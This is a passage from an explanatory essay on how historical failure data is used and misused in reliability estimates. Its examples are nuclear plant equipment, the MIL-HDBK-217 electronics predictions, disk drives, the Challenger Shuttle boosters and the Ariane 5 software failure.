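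The most important records here are for the diesel generators, which faced 162 unplanned demands after a loss of voltage between 1997 and 2003 (excluding a group of generators that serve one particular pump system). One failed to start, four failed while taking up load or in the first hour, and three failed later, for a total of eight failures. The runs averaged about eight hours, and the standard figure of 0.013 for an eight-hour run predicts about two failures. If that figure were correct, the chance of eight or more failures would be about 0.002.

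The observed proportion, about 0.05, is half the 0.10 estimated for 1970, whereas the EPIX figure is an eighth of it. On this evidence, the old estimate was much less pessimistic about real emergencies than the comparison with EPIX suggests. However, with only eight failures, the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.025 to 0.09, and operators corrected two of the eight.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The team's statistical tests assumed that all plants had the same failure rate in the event-report data, which can make a difference look more significant than it is. Plant staff also estimated the EPIX demand counts, and an overestimate would make the failure rate too low. But better designs or maintenance cannot explain the gap between the two sets of data, because both describe the same equipment in roughly the same years. The gap may exist because scheduled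 tests are easier to pass, since staff can prepare for them.

### Digital control components

Whether an electronic part seemed to have improved could depend on how analysts counted failures. In *Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability*, Eide (2016) examined instrumentation and control (I&C) parts of two Westinghouse systems that shut down the reactor or start safety equipment. He compared data from 1998 to 2015 with an earlier study that covered 1984 to 1995. The probability of failure on demand had fallen by a factor of about eight for a logic card, from 0.00038 to 0.000048, but had risen by a factor of about six for a processor, from 0.000097 to 0.00061.

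The earlier study assumed that staff would notice every processor failure and repair it within about 12 hours. It found a rate of 8.1 failures per million hours, and multiplying by 12 gives 0.000097. Eide also counted failures that stay hidden until the next test, which can disable a processor for months. His processor data included the equivalent of 1.5 failures that staff noticed, because he counted an event as a fraction of a failure when the report was unclear about what had happened. The data also included one hidden failure in 2,482 test demands, which accounts for nearly all of Eide's 0.00061.

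If Eide had treated all 2.5 failures as the earlier study did, his data would have given about 0.4 failures per million hours, one twentieth of the earlier rate. The same record can therefore be read as a sixfold deterioration or a twentyfold improvement. Eide warns that the apparent deterioration may be misleading.

The logic card's improvement does not depend on this choice. Even if only tests revealed the card's failures, as the earlier study assumed, the later record gives a failure probability between five and six times lower. It is less certain that the cards themselves got better. When one failed, plants sometimes replaced similar cards as a precaution, which prevents failures that would otherwise have been recorded. Another study, of some Westinghouse plants between 2007 and 2011, put the card's failure probability at 0.00041, no lower than in the earlier period. That study had much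 less data and started from generic priors, which may have kept its estimate high.

### Why an overstated figure can still mislead

Apart from maintenance outages, chillers and a few other items, the older figures mostly overstated how often equipment would fail in later years. Such errors can do harm because assessments also rank risks, and a figure that is too high for one component makes every other component look less important than it is. Plants and regulators use the ranking to decide what to inspect, test and improve. The NRC uses its plant models to judge how serious an equipment problem is and to review requests for changes to a licence.

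The differences between the older and newer figures in the Korean comparison are enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose that a safety system fails if either its turbine-driven pump or its chiller fails to start and run for 24 hours. With the older figures, the pump's chance of failure is 0.022 and the chiller's is 0.0062, so an engineer relying on them would have concentrated on the pump. With the newer figures, the pump's chance is 0.011 and the chiller's is 0.012, so the engineer would have neglected a component that is just as likely to disable the system.

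Even if every failure figure is three times too high, the ranking of risks can change, because the estimated chance that two independent pumps both fail will be nine times too high. Suppose the real chance of losing both pumps is 0.000009 and the real chance of losing the valve they share is 0.00002, so the valve is the larger risk. The inflated figures would be 0.000081 for the pumps and 0.00006 for the valve, and the pumps would appear to be the larger risk. Overestimating every figure by the same factor therefore makes redundant equipment look worse compared with single components, and it can lead a plant to add a third pump when it should have replaced the valve.

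### Updating the figures and adding local data

To deal with outdated figures, the industry revises them periodically and combines them with each plant's own record. Ma and colleagues' 2020 edition is the third update of the 2007 figures. The first two updates used data from 1998 to 2010 and from 1998 to 2015, so each included all the years covered by the edition before it. The 2020 edition typically covers 2006 to 2020 and shares ten of those years with its predecessor. This overlap makes the estimates more stable but slower to reflect changes in reliability.

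Jeon and colleagues updated the 2007 American figures with local data from 16 Korean pressurised-water reactors, covering the period up to the end of 2012. The records included more than 1,100 complete failures and more than 500 cases of degraded performance, and the researchers counted each degraded case as a fifth of a failure. The updated figures were generally a little higher than the American ones and lower than those in the older source. For one reference plant, the calculated frequency of damage to the reactor core fell by more than 30%.

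The estimates for individual components changed much more. The estimate for turbine-driven pumps failing to start fell from 0.0095 to 0.0025, while the estimate for diesel generators rose from 0.0074 to 0.0097. The estimate for check valves failing to open rose more than fivefold, from 0.000013 to 0.00007. The rate for the Korean valves alone must have been higher still, because the update pulled the estimate towards the American figure. For these valves, the older American figure of 0.0002 may have been closer to the truth than the newer one.

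Korean plants do not test standby equipment for more than an hour, so Jeon and colleagues had no local data on failures later in a run and had to use the American figures unchanged. For turbine-driven pumps, these were the figures for which results from tests and from unplanned demands differed most.

A plant's own record can also go out of date. Earlier NRC studies had found a few plants with unusually poor performance, and the NRC's models gave those plants their own failure rates. When the 2007 team looked at more recent data, most of these plants no longer stood out. They may have fixed their problems, or some may have had bad luck in the earlier period. The team therefore recommended industry averages for most uses. Where an analysis needs an average updated with local data, the team advised first checking that the two are consistent.

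Neither remedy helps with a reactor that has no operating record. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches*, argue that generic data may not represent modernised equipment or new reactor designs, and propose simulating how parts wear out and how staff maintain them. They tested this on a brass coupling in the oil system of a diesel generator, simulating 40 years of cracking and repair to estimate what share of failures would disable two generators together. The result was 0.0023, compared with an industry figure of 0.0138 for generator failures of all kinds. But only one of the 52 generator failures in the historical record involved this part, so combining the two figures gave 0.0136, less than 2% below the industry figure.

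## Electronics handbook predictions compared with failures in service

Electronics designers were borrowing failure figures a decade before the Reactor Safety Study. Their main source has been MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook that grew out of work on vacuum tubes. According to *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015), other sources of failure rates gradually disappeared, partly because defence contracts often required the handbook. Telephone and car companies later adapted its method for their own handbooks.

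The critique is a signed appendix to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a US National Academies report on defence equipment. It collects comparisons of predictions with experience from several industries, but it is not a neutral review, because all three researchers favour a rival approach, physics of failure, which models the processes that make a part break. Das and Pecht also helped write some of the studies they cite.

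### How the handbook builds a prediction

The Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), the main text of the current edition, has a formula for each type of part. For a common kind of transistor it is:

λp = λb × πT × πR × πS × πQ × πE

Here λb is the base failure rate, which the compilers estimated by fitting curves to field and test data. The other terms adjust it for temperature, power rating, voltage, quality and environment. The quality factor depends on how thoroughly the manufacturer has screened the part. The environment factor depends on where the equipment is used, with 14 categories ranging from a laboratory bench to a shell fired from a cannon.

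The designer then adds up the failure rates of all the parts, the circuit board and its connectors. This assumes that the equipment fails if any one of them fails.

Suppose a small radio module in a truck has three parts. One is a surface acoustic wave device, often used as a radio filter. Its figures below come from the handbook, and those for the other two parts are invented for illustration.

| Part | Base rate, per million hours | Temperature | Quality | Environment | Failures per million hours |
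|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio filter | 2.1 | – | 0.1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Transistor | 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Capacitor | 0.005 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Total | | | | | 1.20 |

At a constant failure rate, the mean time between failures (MTBF) is one divided by the rate, or about 833,000 hours here. The filter's quality factor of 0.1 assumes that the manufacturer has put it through ten temperature cycles and tested it at the extremes. Without that screening, the factor is 1, the total rises to 8.76 and the MTBF falls to about 114,000 hours, so one assumption about one part changes the prediction sevenfold. The Department of Defense warns people who review predictions that designers often assume optimistic quality levels and favourable environments, and that many leave parts out.

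This "parts stress" method requires the temperature and electrical load of each part, which designers know only late in a project. For early designs and bids, the handbook has a simpler "parts count" method. The designer multiplies the number of parts of each type by a generic failure rate for the environment and by a quality factor, then adds up the results. The total is usually higher than the failure rate from the parts stress method.

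### Predictions and measured reliability

Peter and colleagues tabulate 14 commercial products, mostly computer and aircraft equipment. Twelve had an MTBF 2 to 12 times the predicted figure. The other two, both aircraft units, had 0.54 and 0.64 times the predicted figure.

The predictions for five computer products came from the telephone industry's handbook, and the table doesn't give a prediction method for six aircraft units. The critique's text also doesn't match its table. In the table, the five computer products lasted two to five times longer than predicted, but the text describes their measured MTBFs as considerably lower than the predictions. According to the text, two other computers exceeded their predictions by three orders of magnitude, but the hours in the table give factors of 7.5 and 11.8. The table lists both predicted and measured hours for nine of the 14 products, and seven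 of those nine lasted longer than predicted.

Military equipment mostly did worse than predicted. Jais, Werner and Das asked agencies across the Department of Defense for predicted mean times between failures (MTBFs) and for results from testing and service. The systems included communications equipment, missile launchers and aviation trainers. For predictions based purely on MIL-HDBK-217 or its derivatives, the predicted MTBF was between 1.2 and 218 times the demonstrated one.

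Cushing and colleagues published results for nine manufacturers' versions of one Army radio, which the Army tested in 1987:

| Manufacturer | Predicted MTBF, hours | Observed MTBF, hours | Predicted divided by observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 |
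| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 |

Six predictions were too optimistic and three too pessimistic. Because all nine radios had the same purpose and went through the same test, differences in use cannot explain much of the spread.

The contrast between commercial and military equipment may come partly from how people used the handbook. The handbook assigns commercial parts a lower quality level than military ones, which raises their predicted failure rate whether or not they are worse. Military contractors often had to meet a required figure. The Department of Defense observed that people who see a prediction only as a number to exceed can usually reach that number without changing the equipment.

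### Comparing designs and planning spares

The handbook's compilers told users never to treat a prediction as the reliability they should expect in service, and argued that the handbook's intended uses did not require predictions that accurate. Designers were to use predictions to choose between designs, find the parts that contribute most to failure and decide whether a system needs a backup. Maintenance planners could use them to work out where a fault was most likely to be.

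This defence works if the errors are similar for every design, because the predictions then still rank the designs correctly. The errors in the radio test were not similar. The predictions differed by less than a factor of four, while the observed MTBFs differed by a factor of 135. Manufacturers D and E had the same prediction, but D's radio ran about 12 times as long between failures as E's.

The predictions still contained some information about the ranking. In 24 of the 35 pairs of radios with different predictions, or 69%, the radio with the higher prediction did better, compared with the half expected by chance. A buyer who chose the radio with the highest prediction would have got the second most reliable one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, is about 0.54. With only nine radios, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero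 about one time in seven.

The predictions were worse at ranking equipment of different kinds. Jais and colleagues concluded from rank correlations that the predictions could not be used to compare systems. For the nine commercial products with both predicted and observed hours, the rank correlation is zero.

None of these comparisons directly tests the handbook's most defensible use, comparing two versions of one design that differ in a few parts. Many errors would cancel because most of the parts are the same. Peter and colleagues object that the handbook can mislead designers even here. Its formulas account for steady temperature but not for repeated heating and cooling, which often does more damage. A designer who follows them may pay for extra cooling without addressing the main cause of failure.

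Using the predictions to plan spares is harder to defend, because spares planning depends on the actual number of failures. For 10,000 hours of operation, the prediction for manufacturer E's radio implies five failures, and the test result implies about 196. A depot that stocked spares to match the prediction would soon run out. For manufacturer F's radio, the prediction implies about four failures and the test result between one and two, so the depot would buy too many spares.

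### Why the predictions were wrong

As with nuclear equipment, many old failure rates became too high as parts improved, and electronic parts changed much faster than pumps. The 1965 edition used a single rate of 0.4 failures per million hours for all standard single-chip integrated circuits. Later editions linked the rate to chip complexity, which caused problems as chips grew more complex. When engineers extended a model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips, it predicted an MTBF of 13 seconds.

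New kinds of device typically went five to eight years without a handbook entry, and some existing entries, such as those for connectors, went more than 20 years without an update. Engineers whose part was missing had to use the entry for the closest older part, so a reliable new part could be assigned the higher failure rate of its predecessor.

A second error usually makes predictions too optimistic. The sum covers only failures of parts and their connections, so it omits those that arise outside any single part, from design mistakes, software, manufacturing, handling or poor maintenance. In certain aircraft systems in 1971, parts caused about half of all failures, so the true total would have been about twice the prediction even if every part's rate were exactly right. The omission mattered more as parts improved. Peter and colleagues cite two surveys of electronic systems from the 1990s,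 in which parts caused only 22% and 16% of failures. On the same assumption, the true total would be about 4.5 times the prediction in the first case and about six times in the second.

Errors from outdated part failure rates and from omitted causes of failure can cancel out. If parts cause 22% of failures and their listed rates are 4.5 times too high, the predicted total will be almost exactly correct. Agreement with service data would then not show that the method will work for the next design, which might have newer parts or more software.

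The third cause is that the 1991 handbook assumes a constant failure rate for every part except motors. But solder joints crack after many cycles of heating and cooling, and units with manufacturing defects tend to fail early. Data from 1971 showed semiconductor failure rates falling for many thousands of hours. The telephone and car industries responded by extending the early-life period in their own standards, to 10,000 hours for telephone equipment and 100,000 hours for cars. Since 100,000 hours is more than 11 years of continuous use, much equipment would never reach the period of constant failure rate that the formulas describe.

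### Stated failure rates and replacements of disk drives

Disk drives provide a much larger sample. Manufacturers typically estimate a new drive's failure rate from accelerated tests or from field data on earlier products, and print a mean time to failure on the datasheet. *Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared these figures with replacement records for about 100,000 drives at supercomputing sites and internet companies. The records came from seven data sets, which covered between one month and five years.

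The drives' datasheets gave mean times to failure of 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 hours, equivalent to failure rates of 0.58% to 0.88% a year. A mean of 1,000,000 hours means that about nine of every 1,000 drives running continuously should fail in a year, not that a drive will last 1,000,000 hours (114 years). The average replacement rate for drives less than five years old was 3.01% a year, 3.4 times the highest datasheet rate. Among groups of drives of the same type at the same site or company, it ranged from 0.5% to 13.5%. Only two groups had rates below those on their datasheets. Their drives were less than a year old and had only 16 replacements between them.

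The replacement rate can be higher than the failure rate because customers decide for themselves when a drive is faulty, and many replace one as soon as it responds too slowly in a test. One manufacturer reported finding nothing wrong with 43% of returned drives. If that share applied to all the replacements, the average failure rate would fall to about 1.7%, still roughly twice the highest datasheet rate. Some of the drives in which the manufacturer found no fault may have had faults that appeared only in the customer's system.

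The records can also undercount faults. One site replaced 11,000 drives in October 2006 because a lubricant had broken down and caused errors in writing data. The manufacturer eventually agreed that the drives were defective, but the site's data did not record these replacements as failures.

The replacement rate also rose with age. The industry's usual model has a high rate in the first year and a steady rate from the second year to the fifth. In a cluster with a five-year log, Schroeder and Gibson found that the rate nearly doubled from year to year early on and was 7 to 10 times the datasheet rate in the fourth and fifth years. They saw little sign of early failures, although factory and installation tests may have caught those before the logs began.

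Replacements in this cluster also came in groups. In nearly 20% of months, staff replaced 20 or more drives. If drives failed independently at a constant rate, the chance of such a month would be less than 0.24%. Ageing explains part of this, but replacement counts in successive weeks and months were still correlated within individual years. Storage systems that keep data on several drives rely on staff replacing a failed drive before the next one fails, so assuming that drives fail independently understates the risk of losing data.

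Expensive drives were replaced no less often than cheap ones, and in one cluster that used both, the rates were almost the same. Schroeder and Gibson suggest that operating conditions, such as temperature, handling and workload, may matter more than the type of drive. If so, the rate for a different model at the same site may predict a drive's replacement rate better than the rate for the same model at another site.

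### The handbook's status and successors

The Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995), an update to the 1991 text, made the handbook "for guidance only", so contractors no longer had to follow it. General Motors banned its use in 1996, but 80% of respondents to a 2008 Navy survey said they still used it. A 2011 Army regulation barred the handbook from requests for bids because it could lead to "erroneous and misleading reliability predictions". Relyence, which sells reliability software, lists the 1995 update as the current release.

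Peter and colleagues want the Department to cancel the handbook and require physics-of-failure models for critical components. Such models can show a designer why a part will break, but they require detailed knowledge of materials and conditions of use, which the researchers admit is often missing. The critique has no table comparing physics-of-failure predictions with service records, so it does not show how much more accurate the models would be.

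Other organisations have tried to fix the method. The French aerospace and defence industry's FIDES guide accounts for failures arising in development, production and maintenance. The telephone industry's handbook, now called Telcordia SR-332, lets users update its failure rates with their own data. In one study of cooling fans, SR-332's predictions of mean time between failures were wrong by 70% to 300%, while those from MIL-HDBK-217 were wrong by 469% to 663%.

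A further successor, 217Plus, adjusts the sum of the part rates according to how well the manufacturer manages design, production and purchasing. Nicholls (2007), who worked for the centre that developed it, presents it in *New Reliability Prediction Methodology Incorporates Field and Test Experience* as a way to add field and test data by Bayesian methods. If the new product evolved from an earlier one, the analyst can start with the predecessor's field record and adjust it for the differences. This captures failures from software and handling that a list of parts would miss, provided that the new product is designed, built and used in much the same way. Peter and colleagues object that 217Plus still relies on constant failure rates and does not account for common-cause failures.

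## Which earlier rockets to count for the Space Shuttle booster

Engineers who used MIL-HDBK-217 accepted that the record of older parts was relevant, though they might argue about which entry fitted a new part. NASA's managers did not accept that the record of earlier solid rockets was relevant to the Space Shuttle's boosters. Each Shuttle took off with two large solid rocket boosters, and by the mid-1980s other solid rockets had flown thousands of times and failed fairly often. On 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, a seal in one booster failed and the Shuttle Challenger broke up, killing its crew of seven.

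The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report, describes estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew that ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA would expect to lose one Shuttle in more than 270 years of daily launches.

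### The historical count and NASA's objection

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, made the historical estimate. He counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights, or about 1 in 25.

Feynman thought this figure was too high for an established design, because the count included the first few flights of new rockets, when engineers were still finding and fixing design errors. For mature rockets he suggested 1 in 50. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, the figure might fall below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the time. All these figures are for one rocket. The Shuttle had two, so the chance of a booster failure on each flight was almost twice as high.

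NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew. In a 1985 document on the plutonium launches, they wrote that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also cited the past success of crewed flight to defend relying on engineering judgement rather than numerical probabilities. Feynman noted that they were using this record to avoid using the historical failure rate.

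*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces a NASA chart with two other early predictions of the chance of losing the crew. Weatherwax's analysis gave 1 in 35, and Wiggins's gave 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the two boosters accounted for all of Weatherwax's figure, the risk would be about 1 in 70 per booster, between Feynman's figures for mature rockets and for special care. NASA's own figure is not entirely clear. Bryan O'Connor, its director of space shuttle operations, later said the estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

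### What each choice implies

A reference class is the group of past cases from which an analyst takes a rate. The table shows what each choice of reference class implies for the 24 flights before Challenger, which used 48 boosters, and for the whole programme of 135 flights, which used 270. It assumes that boosters fail independently and at a constant rate. Management's figure covered every way of losing a Shuttle, but the table assigns all of that risk to the boosters, which favours management's figure by raising the booster failure rate it implies.

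| Rockets counted | Failure per booster | Booster failure per flight | Chance of 24 flights without one | Expected booster failures in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier solid rockets | 1 in 25 | 1 in 13 | 14% | 10.8 |
| Mature solid rockets | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 | 38% | 5.4 |
| Mature, with special care | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 62% | 2.7 |
| Crewed solid rockets | No earlier flights | – | – | – |
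| None (management's figure) | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.001 |

Counting only mature rockets left out some of the most relevant evidence, because the Shuttle booster was itself a new design and the fault that destroyed Challenger was a design error of the kind that early flights reveal. Cross and Vesely observe in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have failed significantly more often in early flights than risk models predicted, because the models usually describe a mature vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights. By that standard, the Shuttle was still in its early period when Challenger was lost on flight 25.

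The full count also has problems, because it covers many designs and a failure that ruined one rocket's mission might not have destroyed a Shuttle. Even for the Shuttle's own boosters, "failure" needs a definition. Owen's *Shuttle Propulsion System Major Events and the Final 22 Flights* lists the loss of both boosters on the fourth flight as a major event, but the crew completed the mission and returned safely. An analyst studying booster reuse would count both losses as failures, though neither would count in an estimate of the risk to the crew.

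The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) also used a failure rate of 1 in 50 for mature solid motors, and therefore 1 in 25 for a pair. It recommended dividing this figure among the ways a motor can fail, then asking how the Shuttle differed from earlier designs on each. For example, the joints between the Shuttle booster's segments resembled those of the Titan III rocket. The Shuttle's joints had a second sealing ring, which suggested a lower failure rate, but the shape of their insulation suggested a higher one. With this method, the analyst starts from the earlier rockets' failure rate and has to justify each departure from it.

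Counting only crewed solid rockets would have provided no data, because earlier American astronauts had flown on liquid-fuelled rockets. *Solid Rocket Booster (SRB)*, by Kanner, Freeland and colleagues, describes the Shuttle's booster as the only human-rated, recoverable and refurbishable solid rocket ever flown. Adding the liquid-fuelled rockets would not have supported management's figure, because even a hundred crewed launches without a loss would give a 95% upper limit of about 3 in 100 on the probability of loss per launch.

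NASA had reason to expect crewed rockets to be safer, because it inspected them more carefully. Feynman allowed for this extra care by halving the failure rate. For management's figure to be right, the care would have had to cut the failure rate of mature rockets by a factor of about 4,000, and Feynman found no evidence of an effect near that size.

Counting no earlier rockets leaves only the booster's own record. Before the first flight, that meant ground tests alone. By January 1986, 48 boosters had flown without a catastrophic failure, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 17 per booster. Excluding earlier rockets because the booster was new should therefore have widened the range of possible failure rates to include some higher than any in the table. Management instead treated the booster's newness as a reason for a lower estimate.

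An estimate from a system's own record also depends on which part of the record is used, as Feynman's figures for the Shuttle's liquid-fuelled main engines show. The engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. A mission needed about 500 seconds from each engine, so the whole record gives one serious failure in 31 engine missions, while the second half alone gives one in 83. Feynman allowed for the repairs and guessed at one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or one in 500 engine missions. Other estimates of the total risk from the engines ranged from an independent consultant's 1 or 2 in 100 to management's 1 in 100,000. No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle, but even a risk of 1 in 100 per flight would have given about a 26% chance of that result.

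### What the first 24 flights showed

The successful flights before Challenger were only weak evidence for management's figure. Those successes were almost certain if the figure was right, and had a 38% chance if the boosters failed as often as mature rockets. They therefore favoured management's figure by about 2.6 to 1, far too little to outweigh a record of 121 failures.

An analyst could have combined the record of mature rockets with the Shuttle's own. A beta prior with parameters 0.5 and 24.5 has a mean of 1 in 50, the failure rate of mature rockets, but carries the weight of only 25 earlier firings, to allow for differences between the Shuttle's boosters and other rockets. After 48 Shuttle booster firings without a failure, the mean falls to 0.5/73, or about 1 in 146 per booster. That is roughly 1 in 74 per flight, still more than 1,000 times management's figure.

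Counting each flight only as a success discarded information. Johnson's (2012) *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* lists 14 of the 24 flights as having problems with the rubber O-rings meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the booster's joints. On some flights the gas had eroded a ring or blown past it.

Officials took the safe return of flights with eroded O-rings as evidence that the damage was acceptable. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong and left no safety factor. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than others, and the formula used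 to calculate it was off by a factor of two for some of the data points it was fitted to.

The National Academies' procedure includes a worked example of how to use such near misses. It takes data from 23 earlier flights and fits a curve for how the chance of erosion depends on temperature. It then estimates the chance of a failure at the 31°F forecast for Challenger's joints:

1. The chance that gas would erode the first ring in a given joint was 0.95, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to almost 1.
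2. If it did, the chance that gas would also blow past the ring was 0.29, so the chance of both was about 0.28.
3. In two of the seven earlier cases with both, the second ring had eroded too. Multiplying by 2/7 gives about 0.08 per joint.
4. No second ring had ever failed, so the chance that an eroded one would fail had to come from engineering judgement.

The two boosters had six such joints in total. Assuming the joints failed independently, the risk for the flight was about 5% if the last probability was 10%, and about 22% if it was 50%. The example was meant only to illustrate the method, and the people who compiled it knew which joint had failed. It also extends the curve well below 53°F, the temperature of an earlier flight with badly damaged seals. Still, it shows how much an average over all launches can understate the risk of a launch in cold weather.

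### The full record and NASA's retrospective assessment

NASA lost two crews in 135 Shuttle flights, but only the Challenger accident counts as a catastrophic booster failure. Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003 because debris had damaged its heat protection during launch. The observed failure rate is therefore one in 270 boosters, or one in 135 flights, with a 90% interval from about 1 in 29 to 1 in 2,600 flights. Feynman's figure of 1 in 50 with special care lies inside this range, and his figure of 1 in 25 for mature rockets lies just outside it. Management's figure is nearly 40 times lower than the bottom of the range.

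NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, but this comparison treats the boosters as one unchanging design. One of the 50 boosters flown up to and including the accident failed. None of the 220 flown afterwards did, and Johnson lists seal problems on only four of those later flights. The early proportion happens to equal the historical rate for mature rockets, though a count that stops at the first failure tends to overstate the rate. The estimates made before 1986 were for the original booster, so the later flights are a somewhat unfair test of them.

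NASA revisited the question near the end of the programme. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the final probabilistic model of the Shuttle, which drew on 30 years of flight experience, to calculate how risky key flights had been given their design at the time. Benjamin and colleagues give the results as a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight and 1 in 10 on the flights that followed. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes press reports that gave slightly different figures, 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

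If the risk of losing the crew was 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing 24 flights without losing a crew was about 8%. NASA may have been lucky, but the calculation may also be too pessimistic. The model included what engineers had learned from both accidents, so it was bound to assign substantial risk to the boosters and to debris. The accidents therefore cannot independently confirm its figures. Those figures cover every cause of losing the crew, so they should be higher than any estimate for the boosters alone.

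Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps rather than gradually as NASA gained experience. It hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, changes after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. It later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris struck the Shuttle. A count of safe flights would have given little warning of this increase. Over the whole programme, the risk fell almost tenfold.

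Benjamin and colleagues also removed from the model what the accidents had revealed. They estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. With the actual risk at 1 in 10, such an assessment would have given about 1 in 50. The record of mature solid rockets gave 1 in 25 for the boosters alone. That estimate didn't require anyone to understand the weakness in the joints, because a historical failure rate includes failures whose causes nobody foresaw.

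### What one booster loss can show

The single booster failure, on the 25th flight, gives almost no reason to prefer one group of earlier rockets to another, because it was about equally likely under each group's failure rate. The chance that the first failure would come on exactly that flight is 1.1% using the rate for all solid rockets, 1.5% using the rate for mature ones, and 1.2% using the rate for mature ones with special care.

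Under management's figure, the chance is about 0.001%. Challenger therefore favours the mature-rocket figure over management's by about 1,500 to 1. Someone who had given management's figure a 99% probability and the mature-rocket figure 1% should have considered the mature-rocket figure more likely after the accident. But the accident does not rule out every low estimate. A rate of 1 in 1,000 per booster, which Feynman thought unattainable, gives a chance of about 0.2%, only eight times lower than the chance under the mature-rocket figure.

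The Shuttle case is also famous because it ended in disaster. Engineers may have ignored unfavourable records in other cases and been right, but those cases attract less attention. One example can show that discarding a record may cause a very large error, but not how often it does.

Although the shuttle had only one booster failure in 135 flights, that is enough to show the size of the error in each estimate. Measured against that rate, the rate for all solid rockets was about 11 times too high, the rate for mature rockets was about five times too high, and management's figure was about 740 times too low. Using the wrong rockets' record could have led NASA to fly less often or spend money on unnecessary precautions. Managers instead set the whole record aside and kept a figure that gave them no reason to stop flying while the seals were eroding.

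## Software reuse and the claim that a replacement is no worse

The engineers who built Ariane 5, a European rocket, relied on a record that no longer applied, whereas NASA's managers had rejected one that was relevant to their boosters. Ariane 5's guidance units ran almost the same software that had worked well on Ariane 4. On 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds into Ariane 5's first flight, both units shut down and the rocket broke up.

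### Ariane 5's first flight

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one unprotected number conversion. The rocket had two guidance units, called inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and movement and had identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the backup.

The conversion was part of a routine that aligned the units before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had let the routine run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that a late hold in the countdown would not force them to repeat an alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature. The board presumed that the project kept it because people thought it unwise to change software that worked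 well on Ariane 4.

The failure went as follows:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4.
2. A variable related to this velocity grew beyond 32,767, the largest value that a 16-bit signed integer can hold.
3. The software tried to convert the variable from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one. This caused an error, and the backup unit's processor shut down, as its specification required.
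4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed for the same reason.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer used as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected only four, to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity, and reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true on Ariane 4 for the variable that caused the error, but the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the assumption against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

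The software's failure probability therefore depended almost entirely on the operational profile. On Ariane 4, the variable could not reach the limit, so this fault was very unlikely to cause a failure. On Ariane 5's trajectory, failure was close to certain, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. A thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would have lowered the estimated failure rate without providing any evidence about this fault.

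A ground test with Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. In simulations of the whole rocket, engineers replaced the guidance units with software models, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. The inquiry board thought it risky to assume that separate qualification or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. It recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

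### Why an identical backup did not help

Ariane's designers had planned mainly for random hardware failures. If a chip fails in one unit, it makes sense to shut that unit down and switch to the other, which is unlikely to fail at the same moment. But a software fault is present in both units, and both receive nearly the same inputs, so they are likely to fail together.

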